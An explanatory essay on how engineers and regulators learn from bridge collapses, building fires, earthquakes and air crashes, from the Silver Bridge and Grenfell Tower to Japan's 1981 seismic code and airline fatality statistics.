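The Silver Bridge crossed the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. It hung from chains of *eyebars*, long flat steel bars with a hole at each end for a pin. Each link had only two eyebars side by side. On 15 December 1967, after 39 years of service, one eyebar snapped at a crack about a tenth of an inch deep. The other bar in the link slipped off the pin, the chain broke, and the whole bridge fell in about a minute, killing 46 people.

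Corrosion had slowly enlarged the crack inside the joint, where inspectors could not have seen it without taking the joint apart. Congress still responded with a law on inspection, because the disaster had drawn attention to the lack of a national inspection system. Rules issued in 1971 required states to inspect their highway bridges at least every two years. Regular inspection can find rust, visible cracks and washed-out foundations, but it probably would not have saved the Silver Bridge. A second bar on each side of the pin might have saved it. Designers have since paid much more attention to *redundancy*, which means giving the load another path if one part breaks.

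Officials also closed and demolished a bridge of nearly the same design upstream at St. Marys, though bridge engineers can rarely apply a lesson so directly.

### Does a major bridge fall every thirty years?

In the 1970s Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, studied bridges that had failed because engineers stretched an established design too far. He and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, examined 143 accidents and pointed out in 1977 that the major failures of this kind had occurred roughly 30 years apart.

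| Year | Bridge | Form | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girder with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways and twisted |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind exceeded what the designer had allowed for |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compression members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind drove the deck into growing oscillations |
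| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Thin steel plates buckled |

Sibly and Walker argued that in each form of bridge, a factor that hardly mattered in the early, smaller examples became decisive as the bridges grew. Wind on suspension bridges is the clearest case. Wind had wrecked several early suspension bridges, so John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, stiffened his with trusses and diagonal stays. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking of wind as a danger and gradually left out the trusses and stays. Several bridges built before Tacoma Narrows showed warning signs, among them the Thousand Islands Bridge, whose oscillations Sibly and Walker called potentially destructive.

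*Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) summarises Petroski's explanation that a run of successes encourages designers to be more daring until a collapse surprises everyone. In his account, they then turn to a new form and treat it carefully, so it succeeds and the cycle begins again. At the Dee, the government inspector disliked the design but virtually admitted passing it because so many similar bridges were standing. Thirty years is roughly a professional generation, long enough for the people who remember why a rule exists to retire.

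The evidence that major bridge failures recur at regular intervals is weak. It consists of five dates, separated by gaps of 28 to 33 years. Sibly chose the cases after the fact, and the pattern excludes other disasters. The Silver Bridge does not count, presumably because a crack brought it down. Petroski also excludes the Minneapolis highway bridge that fell in 2007, because its designers had simply made some connecting plates too thin. These exclusions make sense in a study of overambitious design, but anyone who can pick a handful of "major" failures from 143 accidents has a good chance of finding a regular spacing. Brady reports that Sibly and Walker offered the pattern only as "a point for discussion".

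Petroski's prediction did not come true either. In 1993 he suggested that the next failure was due around 2000 and would probably involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables that run directly to the towers. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported this as a forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically. Some cable-stayed bridges did vibrate alarmingly, with cables on one Chinese bridge swinging by as much as four feet, but engineers fitted dampers to control the vibrations.

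Petroski then proposed two footbridges as the failure he had predicted, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. Both swayed sideways soon after opening, in 1999 and 2000, because people adjusted their steps to the movement and made it worse. The builders of the Paris bridge had tested it with 150 people dancing, but had not tested for this effect. The footbridges are good examples of a neglected factor becoming important, but both could be repaired, and neither was the catastrophe Petroski had expected. Discover suggested that the Minneapolis collapse might have been the predicted failure, seven years late. If a swaying footbridge or a late collapse from an unrelated cause can fulfil the prediction, almost nothing could refute it. Petroski has named about 2030 as the next test.

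His account of complacency is better supported than the timetable, because it is based on what designers knew and ignored in each case. In *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, Petroski (1995) adds that engineers seem to have paid the least attention to past failures when their technology was changing fastest.

### Margins in place of experience

Engineers can't decide how strong to make a bridge by watching a thousand copies of it, so they need another method. The oldest is the *safety factor*, the strength of a part divided by the load expected on it. A girder that can carry 205 tonnes and is expected to carry at most about 100 has a safety factor of 2.05.

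The trouble is that a safety factor takes no account of how sure anyone is of the two numbers. Suppose that girders of this kind carry 205 tonnes on average before they break, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 24. Suppose also that the heaviest load in a girder's lifetime averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 18. The *reliability index*, β, is the average gap between strength and load, divided by the uncertainty in that gap:

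β = (average strength − average load) / √(strength deviation² + load deviation²)

β = (205 − 100) / √(24² + 18²) = 105 / 30 = 3.5

If strength and load vary independently and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x standard deviations from the average. When β is 3.5, this probability is about 0.00023, or 1 in 4,300. Doubling both standard deviations would leave the safety factor at 2.05 but lower β to 1.75 and raise the probability of failure to about 1 in 25.

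The main US bridge code, first published in 1994, has a target β of 3.5 for an ordinary girder over a 75-year life, which works out to an average calculated risk of about 1 in 320,000 a year. Designers do not normally calculate β themselves, because the code gives them multipliers for loads and strengths, chosen so that a typical design comes out near the target. The code's writers picked 3.5 after calculating β for bridges designed under the older rules, many of which had served well, so the target is based partly on experience as well as on theory.

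The result applies to single girders rather than whole bridges, and only to the loads and kinds of failure that the engineers included, so it doesn't forecast how many bridges will fall. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that human errors were the dominant causes. At Quebec, a calculation of β would have used the wrong weight. At Tacoma Narrows, the designers followed accepted practice, and β could have looked excellent because nobody's equations for bridges included flutter. Extra strength helps when a load is somewhat larger than expected, but stronger steel alone would not have stopped the deck from twisting.

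### The Key Bridge

Engineers designed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore using the American bridge rules of 1969, which did not cover ship collisions. On 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship, lost power while leaving the port and hit one of the bridge's main piers. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, traced the blackout to a single loose wire. A badly placed label had stopped the wire from fitting fully into its connector.

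Bridge engineers had known for decades that a ship could bring down a bridge. In May 1980 a freighter knocked down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, killing 35 people. The investigation led to research, and in 1991 the association of state highway officials, AASHTO, published a method for calculating the risk. New bridges on the national highway system now have to meet the method's risk limits. For older bridges, AASHTO only recommended the calculation, and no federal agency could require it. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, never did the calculation for that bridge.

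The Key Bridge also had a near miss in 1980, when a container ship called the *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering and hit the same pier. A crushable fender of concrete and timber stopped the ship, and the fender was then rebuilt to its original design. But the *Dali* weighed about ten times as much as the *Blue Nagoya*. In 2023 inspectors rated the pier protection as in place and working properly, but they were judging its condition and had not been asked whether it could stop a modern ship.

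After the collapse the NTSB did the missing calculation, which NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) sets out. For each pier and type of ship, the expected number of collapses a year is:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships that pass in a year. PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, PG is the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier, and PC is the probability that the impact brings down the bridge. PF adjusts for anything that shields the pier. For the Key Bridge, the results added up to a 0.0029 chance of collapse each year, or about 1 in 340. The limit for a bridge of its importance is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

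Ocean-going ships made 3,775 passages under the bridge in 2023, so the calculated risk of collapse per passage was less than one in a million. Even at the 2023 level of traffic, the chance of collapse during the bridge's 47 years would have been only about 13%, and ships had been smaller for much of that time. The owner should have expected a long record of safe passages whether or not the bridge met the limit, and could have learned whether it did only by calculating the risk.

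The NTSB named 68 other bridges, with 30 owners, that predated the 1991 method and had no assessment based on recent traffic. They included the Golden Gate Bridge and the replacement for the Sunshine Skyway. By November 2025, 13 of the 27 organisations responsible for these bridges had finished the calculations. Eight, including Florida for the new Skyway, reported only results below the limit. The other five had at least one bridge above it. Maryland found that both spans of its Chesapeake Bay Bridge were over the limit. *Bigger, taller Bay Bridge replacement gets federal green light* (Zawodny and Gardner, 2026) reported that the state won federal approval for a replacement a year later.

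Results for other bridges have followed. The Mackinac Bridge in Michigan is below the limit for collapse risk, according to the Mackinac Bridge Authority's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026). Hoodline (2026) gives the Golden Gate's risk as between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 70,000 a year. San Diego's Coronado Bridge is over the limit, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4*.

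The calculation is useful only if someone repeats it as ships and traffic change, and American authorities have been poor at routine reviews of this sort. The Coast Guard requires a review of each critical waterway at least every five years, but its inquiry after the Baltimore collapse found that 18 of the 41 port zones it surveyed had no record of completing one since 2015 (Schuler, 2026, *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*).

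## Do building codes revised after fires and earthquakes save lives?

An earthquake can shake tens of thousands of buildings at once, some built under old rules and some under new ones, which allows a comparison that bridge engineers never get. In Japan, where researchers have studied this closely, buildings that followed the newer rules suffered much less damage. But a new code usually applies only to new buildings and helps only if builders obey it, so people can keep dying in old or badly built ones for decades after engineers have learned the lesson.

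A disaster normally leads to new rules in several steps. Engineers survey the damage and compare the buildings that failed with those that stood. A committee settles on a cause, laboratories test remedies, and the committee drafts new rules. In the United States, a private body usually publishes these as a *model code*, as ASME did for boilers, and they have no force until a state or city adopts them. Japan has a national code, so it doesn't need local adoption. Officials then have to check drawings and visit building sites.

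### Fires in London and New York

The Great Fire of London destroyed about 13,200 houses in September 1666, and Parliament passed a rebuilding act five months later. Everyone could see, without experiments, that timber houses in narrow streets had spread the fire. The act required outer walls of brick or stone, set their thickness for each of four sizes of house, and provided for surveyors to check the work. It covered only the City of London, and in 1676 a fire burned about 600 houses across the river in Southwark. The City never had another peacetime fire on the scale of 1666, although insurers' fire brigades and better pumps also helped.

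By 1911, builders in New York could put up towers that survived fires, but the people inside could still die. That March, a fire on the top three floors of the Asch Building killed 146 workers at the Triangle garment factory, though the building survived and is still in use. A locked door trapped many of the workers, the only outside fire escape collapsed, and the fire brigade's ladders reached only the sixth floor, two floors below the fire.

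New York State set up an investigating commission within about three months of the fire and passed more than 30 laws on factory safety and working conditions by 1914. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, formed a committee on safety to life in 1913 but didn't publish its model code, the Building Exits Code, until 1927, sixteen years after the fire.

### Grenfell Tower

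On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, spread to the recently fitted cladding and killed 72 people. The cladding was made of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

British officials had received many warnings. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, traced them back to 1991, when fire spread up the cladding of Knowsley Heights, a block near Liverpool. After a fatal cladding fire in Scotland in 1999, a parliamentary committee recommended that cladding on tall buildings be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. The government commissioned such tests in 2001, and panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. It neither published the result nor tightened its guidance, which still allowed cladding to qualify through small-scale tests of how its surface burned. Six people died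 in a fire at Lakanal House in London in 2009. The coroner asked for clearer guidance in 2013, but the government still hadn't produced it when Grenfell burned.

Tests for Arconic, which made the panels, showed that they performed much worse when folded into box-like cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the danger and that all 72 deaths were avoidable. Engineers had the evidence they needed from near misses and a realistic test sixteen years before the fire, but the people who controlled the rules did not act on it.

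In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings in England over 18 metres tall. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a regulator that must approve the design of such buildings before work starts, and since September 2026 official guidance has called for a second staircase in new ones. In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the Grenfell Tower inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. Existing buildings have changed much more slowly. In mid-2025, repairs had not begun on about half of the roughly 5,000 blocks the government was tracking for unsafe cladding.

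### The Hong Kong fire

On 26 November 2025, a fire at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong estate under renovation, spread to seven of its eight tower blocks and killed 168 people. *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026) describes how the fire began on a flat roof covered in builders' rubbish, then ignited the netting around the bamboo scaffolding. Flames reached the top of the first block in less than a minute. They climbed at up to 10 metres a second, compared with about eight metres a minute at Grenfell. The netting on that part of the building contained no fire retardant and was slightly cheaper than the netting used elsewhere.

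The independent committee on Hong Kong's Tai Po fire heard 80 witnesses before it reported in October 2026 (Information Services Department, *特首收到大埔火災獨立委員會報告*, 2026). It found that a lit cigarette probably started the fire (ABC News, *Hong Kong's housing minister resigns after fire investigation finds inadequate oversight*, 2026). Foam boards over the windows fed the fire and stopped residents from seeing it. Workers had replaced some staircase windows with removable panels for easier access, which let smoke into the escape routes. The fire alarms had also been shut down. Police questioned 450 residents and could confirm a timely alarm in only two of the seven burning blocks (吴, *香港宏福苑火灾627页报告*, 2026).

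The rules were partly at fault. *Wang Fuk Court fire result of 'systemic failure' in policy* (Wong, 2026) reports that two fire-safety professors told the inquiry that Hong Kong's regulations dealt largely with fires that start indoors. But the committee mostly blamed the main contractor and the project's consultant, which had cut corners and deceived the regulators. Other registered professionals had signed official forms for a fee without doing any real work. The committee added that the "deception succeeded because the regulators' own practices enabled it", since officials had relied on the good faith of the firms they were supposed to check. A stricter rule about netting would have helped little if inspectors had accepted a false certificate for the netting.

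The housing secretary resigned, and the government replaced the unit that had failed to supervise the work, as Xinhua's *HKSAR gov't to push ahead with reforms* (2026) reported. The government has blacked out passages of the public report that might affect criminal trials and promised to release them later, according to *政府公開大埔火災獨立委員會報告* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department.

These histories explain how particular fires killed people and why the remedies should help. They can't show how many lives the rules saved, because nobody compared similar buildings with and without the rules. Researchers have made that comparison for earthquakes.

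### California's schools

An earthquake at Long Beach, California, killed about 120 people on 10 March 1933 and wrecked dozens of schools. It struck just before six in the evening, when the classrooms were empty, but it could have killed thousands of children if it had struck a few hours earlier.

California passed the Field Act a month after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake. The act required state engineers to approve the plans for every new public school and an inspector to watch the construction. The Riley Act set weaker requirements for most other buildings. No school built under the Field Act has collapsed in an earthquake. This is good evidence that the buildings are strong, but weaker evidence that the act saved lives, because the worst Californian earthquakes since then, like the one in Long Beach, struck outside school hours.

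The Field Act did not cover existing schools. California did not set a deadline for school districts to inspect them until 1967 and 1968, according to *Development and present status of seismic evaluation and seismic retrofit* (Okada, 2021). In 1968, 35 years after the Long Beach earthquake, some districts were still using schools built before the act.

### Thirteen years from an earthquake to a code

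The Field Act passed quickly because engineers already knew that plain brick walls collapse in earthquakes. Japan's 1981 code took much longer because engineers first had to work out why buildings that met the existing code had failed. Okada, who worked on the problem for decades, gives the dates.

| Year | Step | Years since the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | The Tokachi-oki earthquake damages new concrete schools | 0 |
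| 1969 | A committee of engineers explains the damage | 1 |
| 1977 | A standard for checking existing concrete buildings appears | 9 |
| Late 1970s | Researchers and engineers agree on a new design method | about 10 |
| 1981 | The national code changes | 13 |
| 1995 | The Kobe earthquake tests the new code, and a law promotes strengthening old buildings | 27 |

The 1968 earthquake killed 52 people and severely damaged only about 20 new concrete buildings, but this damage alarmed engineers because the buildings were well made and met the code. The code required a building to withstand a steady sideways push equal to 20% of its weight. Engineers knew that a severe earthquake could push harder, but they had assumed that low concrete buildings were much stronger than the code required.

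The committee found that this reserve varied greatly. Buildings with many solid walls survived because they were much stronger than the code required. The others had to rely on *ductility*, the ability to bend a long way without losing strength. These buildings survived if they could bend further than the earthquake pushed them, but the code had not required designers to check whether they could.

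Researchers could already calculate how a building moves after its parts begin to yield, but the method was too complicated for an ordinary school or block of flats. They spent most of the 1970s finding a simpler one. The 1981 code uses a coefficient, Ds:

required strength = Ds × the force on the building if it did not yield

For a low concrete building, the code sets that force at roughly the building's full weight. Ds ranges from about 0.3 for a ductile concrete frame to 0.55 for a brittle one, so the brittle building must be nearly twice as strong as the ductile one.

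### Kobe and Kumamoto

The earthquake that struck Kobe on 17 January 1995 killed more than 6,000 people. Buildings designed to Japan's 1981 code had never before been exposed to the highest level on the country's scale of shaking, according to *Devastating buildings Damages and Seismic Design afterwards* (Shinozaki, 2025).

Officials in Nishinomiya, a city next to Kobe, inspected 96,261 buildings to decide who should pay less property tax. Owners of buildings with "heavy" damage received a full year's exemption. *Fragility Curves for Buildings in Japan Based on Damage Surveys*, by Yamaguchi and Yamazaki, sorts the inspected buildings by material and construction date.

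| Material | Built | Buildings | Heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Up to 1951 | 14,016 | 55% |
| Wood | 1952–61 | 9,585 | 41% |
| Wood | 1962–71 | 16,323 | 40% |
| Wood | 1972–81 | 15,996 | 24% |
| Wood | 1982–94 | 12,072 | 6.7% |
| Reinforced concrete | Up to 1971 | 3,200 | 9.4% |
| Reinforced concrete | 1972–81 | 3,413 | 8.0% |
| Reinforced concrete | 1982–94 | 4,385 | 2.2% |

The newest buildings did far better, but they might have done so without the new code. Yamaguchi and Yamazaki warn that ageing may explain much of the difference, especially among wooden houses, because wood rots and termites eat it. Wooden houses had also been improving before the code changed in 1981. Concrete buildings give clearer evidence that the code helped. Damage hardly differed between the two older groups but was almost three-quarters lower in the group built after the change, and gradual ageing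 would not produce such a sudden drop.

Newer buildings might also have stood where the ground shook less. To allow for this, Yamaguchi and Yamazaki estimated how the chance of damage rose with how fast the ground moved. At one metre per second, their curves give a 12% chance of heavy damage for concrete buildings from 1972–81 and 3% for those from 1982–94. For wooden buildings, the figures are 38% and 12%. The city had few instruments, so they estimated the shaking partly from the damage, which makes the correction imperfect. The curve for the newest concrete buildings also fits the data poorly because few of them were badly damaged.

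*Interpretation on Some of Principal Structural Damage During the 1995 Kobe Earthquake* (Seo, Kurita and colleagues, 2004) describes two similar blocks of flats that the local government built on the same site, one just before the 1981 code revision and one just after. Residents of the older block reported worse cracks and front doors jammed so badly that they couldn't get out. Location and age probably don't explain much of the difference, because the blocks shared a site and the older one had not had time to decay much more than its neighbour. However, this is only one pair of buildings, and the evidence comes mostly from a questionnaire.

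The results from Kumamoto, where two severe earthquakes struck in April 2016, are less consistent. *Damage characteristics of wooden buildings by the building age* used aerial photographs of Mashiki, the worst-hit town. It found the highest of four levels of damage in 15% of wooden buildings built before 1981, 11% of those built in 1981–2000 and 2% of newer ones. Where the shaking was strongest, the figures were 21%, 16% and 3%. Engineers who surveyed the centre of Mashiki on the ground found a much larger difference between buildings from before and after the 1981 revision. In their survey, 214 of the 759 wooden buildings from before the revision had collapsed (28%), compared with 76 of the 877 built between 1981 and 2000 (9%) and 7 of the 319 newer ones (2%).

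The two surveys covered different areas and used different criteria for damage, but the newest houses did best in both. Japan had revised its rules for wooden houses again in 2000, adding detailed requirements for the metal fastenings that hold posts and braces together and for spreading walls evenly around the house. Houses built under these rules were also no more than about 16 years old, so some of their advantage may have come from age. *Development of Building Fragility Curves Based on Mashiki Town's Disaster-Victim Certificate Data* (Suto, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2019), which used the town's own records, also found that major damage increased with age.

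These surveys measure damage rather than deaths. But the Kobe earthquake struck before dawn, and falling houses and furniture crushed people in their beds. Houses that stayed up must have saved many lives, though nobody can say exactly how many the code saved.

### Turkey had modern rules too

Turkey revised its earthquake code in 1998, 2007 and 2018. The later versions used much the same ideas about strength and ductility as codes in Japan and California. In February 2023, two earthquakes in the south-east killed more than 53,000 people in Turkey. Many of the buildings that collapsed were old, but some were nearly new. The Rönesans Rezidans, a luxury block in Antakya about ten years old, toppled over and killed hundreds.

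Enforcement had been weak for years. Until 2019, developers could choose the private firms that inspected their work, so strict firms risked losing business. In 2018 the government also offered an amnesty that let owners register illegal buildings for a fee. Owners only had to declare responsibility for a building's safety, and no engineer had to examine it.

Some of the buildings that collapsed may have met the code, because in parts of Antakya the ground shook harder than the code required designers to plan for. Engineers must examine the concrete, the steel and the local shaking before they can tell whether a building failed because the rules were too weak or because the builder ignored them. Tightening the code would help only where the rules were too weak.

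### How long until the next test?

Engineers often design ordinary buildings for the "475-year earthquake". This is a level of shaking that a particular place should experience once every 475 years on average. If such earthquakes arrive at random, the chance of at least one in *t* years is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/475)

For a building that stands for 50 years, this gives 1 − e^(−0.105), or about 10%. The figure is 475 years because engineers first chose a 10% chance in 50 years and then calculated the matching average interval. Like the reliability target for bridges, the 10% was a judgement about how much risk to accept.

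A town has an even chance of waiting more than 329 years for this level of shaking. In the 14 years between the 1981 code and the Kobe earthquake, the chance of such shaking in any one town would have been about 3%. Real faults are less random than the formula assumes, since strain builds up between earthquakes, but the wait is still much longer than an engineer's career. An earthquake will probably never expose a builder who cuts corners, and a century without damage is very weak evidence that a town's buildings are safe.

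Engineers learn sooner by studying earthquakes in other places. Shaking so strong that it hits a given town only once in 475 years on average should hit one of 100 towns about every five years, if the towns are far enough apart not to share earthquakes. The Japanese engineer Toshikata Sano studied the ruins of San Francisco after the 1906 earthquake and promoted reinforced concrete in Japan. In 1912 he proposed a method of designing buildings to withstand a sideways push, which Japan put into law the year after the 1923 Tokyo earthquake. Lessons carry over less easily when countries build differently, and an earthquake can surprise engineers in a town on soft ground when it would not in a town on rock.

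### Breaking joints in the laboratory

Laboratories let engineers test a remedy without waiting for another earthquake. The most important American testing programme followed the Northridge earthquake, which struck Los Angeles in January 1994. Engineers had expected welded steel frames to bend without breaking, but inspectors found cracked joints in more than a hundred buildings, and some cracks ran deep into the columns. None of these buildings collapsed. Many looked almost undamaged because plaster and fireproofing hid the joints, and some owners learned of the damage only after inspectors removed the coverings.

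This was a large near miss, and officials responded faster than Japan's had after 1968. Within the year, they withdrew approval of the standard joint from the main building code in the western states. The federal government funded a research programme that issued interim advice in 1995 and full guidelines in 2000. Researchers built more than a hundred full-size joints and used hydraulic jacks to bend the beams back and forth, a little further each time, until they broke.

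They found several causes. The weld metal was brittle. Welders had left a steel strip under each joint, and the gap beside it acted like the start of a crack. Designers had also begun to use fewer joints, and larger ones than those in the tests that first justified the design. The new rules called for tougher weld metal and for welders to remove the strip at the bottom of the beam. In one new design, fabricators trim the beam a short distance from the column so that it bends there, which reduces the strain on the weld.

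A later version of the rules requires each type of joint to pass a test before anyone uses it in a highly ductile frame. The joint must keep at least 80% of the beam's nominal bending strength when the storey leans sideways by 4% of its height. Most of the evidence for the new joints comes from laboratories, because no large Californian city shook as hard again in the next thirty years.

A *shake table*, a platform that copies the motion of a recorded earthquake, can test a whole building. Japan opened the largest one near Kobe in 2005. That year researchers strengthened one of two nearly identical wooden houses from the 1970s and shook both using a record from the Kobe earthquake. Only the unstrengthened house collapsed. Because the houses were the same age, decay could not explain the difference, though it might have in Nishinomiya.

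### Old buildings

Okada writes that by 1977 Japan had a standard for deciding which existing concrete buildings needed strengthening, or *retrofitting*, but that few owners outside Shizuoka Prefecture used it until the Kobe earthquake. Most of the buildings that collapsed in Kobe dated from before the 1981 code. In *Earthquake Resistant Design of Reinforced Concrete Buildings*, Otani (2004) concluded from the damage that owners should upgrade buildings designed by outdated methods.

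Japan passed a retrofit law within the year and strengthened it in 2005 and 2013. Public schools changed most. The share of public primary and lower secondary school buildings that met the modern standard rose from less than half in 2002 to more than 99% by 2018. The government could order and fund the work on schools, whereas homeowners have to pay a large sum to guard against an earthquake that may not come for centuries.

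Los Angeles began to require owners to strengthen or demolish old brick buildings in 1981. In 2015 it extended the requirement to apartment blocks with weak, open ground floors, a type that had collapsed in the Northridge earthquake, and to old concrete buildings. The San Fernando earthquake had exposed the weakness of such concrete buildings in 1971. Their owners have 25 years from the city's order to finish the work, so some can legally stand unstrengthened into the 2040s.

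## How did airline flying become so safe?

Airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year, so a fault in an airliner can show up within months, whereas a weakness in a building may go unnoticed for centuries until an earthquake. Airlines also have a long safety record, which Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measure by dividing the number of passengers killed by the number of boardings. This gives the chance that someone who boards a flight will die on it, whether from an accident or an attack. MIT News' *Study* reports their worldwide results.

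| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. It halved faster in Barak's figures, every seven and a half years, probably because Barak used deaths per passenger-kilometre. Most crashes happen near takeoff or landing, so longer flights lower the risk per kilometre without making any flight safer.

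In 2018–22, the countries with the worst safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those with the best, though their risk was also halving.

### What one crash does to a year's figures

Airlines had fewer fatal accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but more people died. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted four fatal accidents, down from ten. The fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that deaths rose from 296 to 387 because an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June, killing 260 people.

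The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), used a different set of flights and found that fatal accidents rose from seven to eight. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves out the Air India crash because investigators had not yet established its cause. Boeing therefore counts 67 deaths aboard jets in 2025. Including the crash would raise the total to 308.

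IATA also publishes a *fatality risk* that doesn't depend on the size of the aircraft. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one, and a crash that kills half of them counts as a half. The fatality risk rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights in 2025. With 38.7 million flights that year, a crash without survivors adds about 0.026, so the Air India crash explains only about a quarter of the increase, although it caused most of the deaths.

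Airlines have recently averaged about six fatal accidents a year. Chance alone will often change a number that small by two or three, so longer periods are more informative. IATA counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25.

### How airlines learn from a crash

A crash often kills the witnesses and destroys the evidence. *Flight recorders* preserve some of what would be lost. From 1958, US rules required large turbine airliners to carry a device that scratched their speed, height, heading and vertical acceleration onto metal foil. Cockpit voice recorders followed in the 1960s. Modern flight recorders store hundreds of measurements, so investigators can often see how the pilots moved the controls and how the aircraft responded.

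Someone then has to explain the crash without protecting those responsible. In the United States this is the job of the NTSB, which also investigated the Key Bridge collapse. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control, is part of the transport department. The NTSB has been independent of that department since 1975, so it can blame the FAA, but it can't order the FAA to do anything. Other countries formally have similar arrangements, but IATA found that they had properly completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents in 2019–23, and 19% of those due on accidents in Africa.

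Explaining a crash protects other passengers only if someone changes the other aircraft. Airliner designs stay in use for decades and many aircraft share the same parts, so one wreck can reveal a fault in a whole fleet. When the FAA finds a dangerous fault, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which requires owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type by a deadline or stop flying it. In November 2025, an engine tore away from a 34-year-old MD-11 freighter at Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed 14 people. Within four days, the FAA had barred MD-11s from flying until their owners inspected them. A directive can still miss the real problem, as happened after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018.

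Airlines also need to hear about mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 NASA started a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. The FAA pays for the system but doesn't run it, because pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

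Pilots can report only what they notice, so many airlines download flight-recorder data after ordinary flights and search it for events such as steep approaches and late braking. By 2024 an American programme was pooling information from 45 airlines, and a contractor was removing details that identified the airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

### The 83% claim

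The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, or CAST, brings the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions together to study accident data and choose which remedies to adopt first. It was formed after a series of crashes in the mid-1990s. In response to the crashes, a White House commission set a goal in 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). Fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

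The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)'s *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". Like IATA's measure, this counts a crash that kills 30 of the 120 people on board as 0.25. US airlines' 65 serious accidents in 2000–2022 added up to 13.9 planeloads. Dividing such a total by the number of flights gives the risk per flight. A fall of 83% in that risk would leave about a sixth of it.

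An outside study, Barnett (2015), found an even larger fall. The death risk per flight on US airlines dropped 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15. But 1994–96 was an unusually bad period, and the risk would probably have fallen afterwards even without CAST. An earlier study, *Airline Safety*, put the risk on a group of US jet airlines at about 1 in 11 million for 1977–86. From that level, the risk fell about 80% by 2007–15, but this took three decades. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not cover the same airlines.

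The drop also can't be credited to CAST alone, since the FAA itself attributes part of it to new aircraft and regulations. Individual fixes offer better evidence, because we can trace each one from the crash to the remedy and check whether that kind of crash became less common.

### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its cabin was pressurised so that it could fly high, and the pressure stretched the metal skin a little on every flight. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying Comets. Engineers didn't know the cause, so they made dozens of changes to cover every possibility they could think of. Flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

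Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a complete Comet into a water tank, with its wings sticking out through the sides. They filled the cabin with water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights, while hydraulic jacks bent the wings. As in the boiler inspectors' test, the water kept a rupture from becoming an explosion, so the metal would stay in place for them to examine.

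The cabin split after 3,057 flights, of which 1,221 were real and the rest simulated. A fatigue crack had started at the corner of an opening in the skin, where the stress was far higher than the designers had calculated. Wreckage that the navy recovered off Elba showed the same kind of failure.

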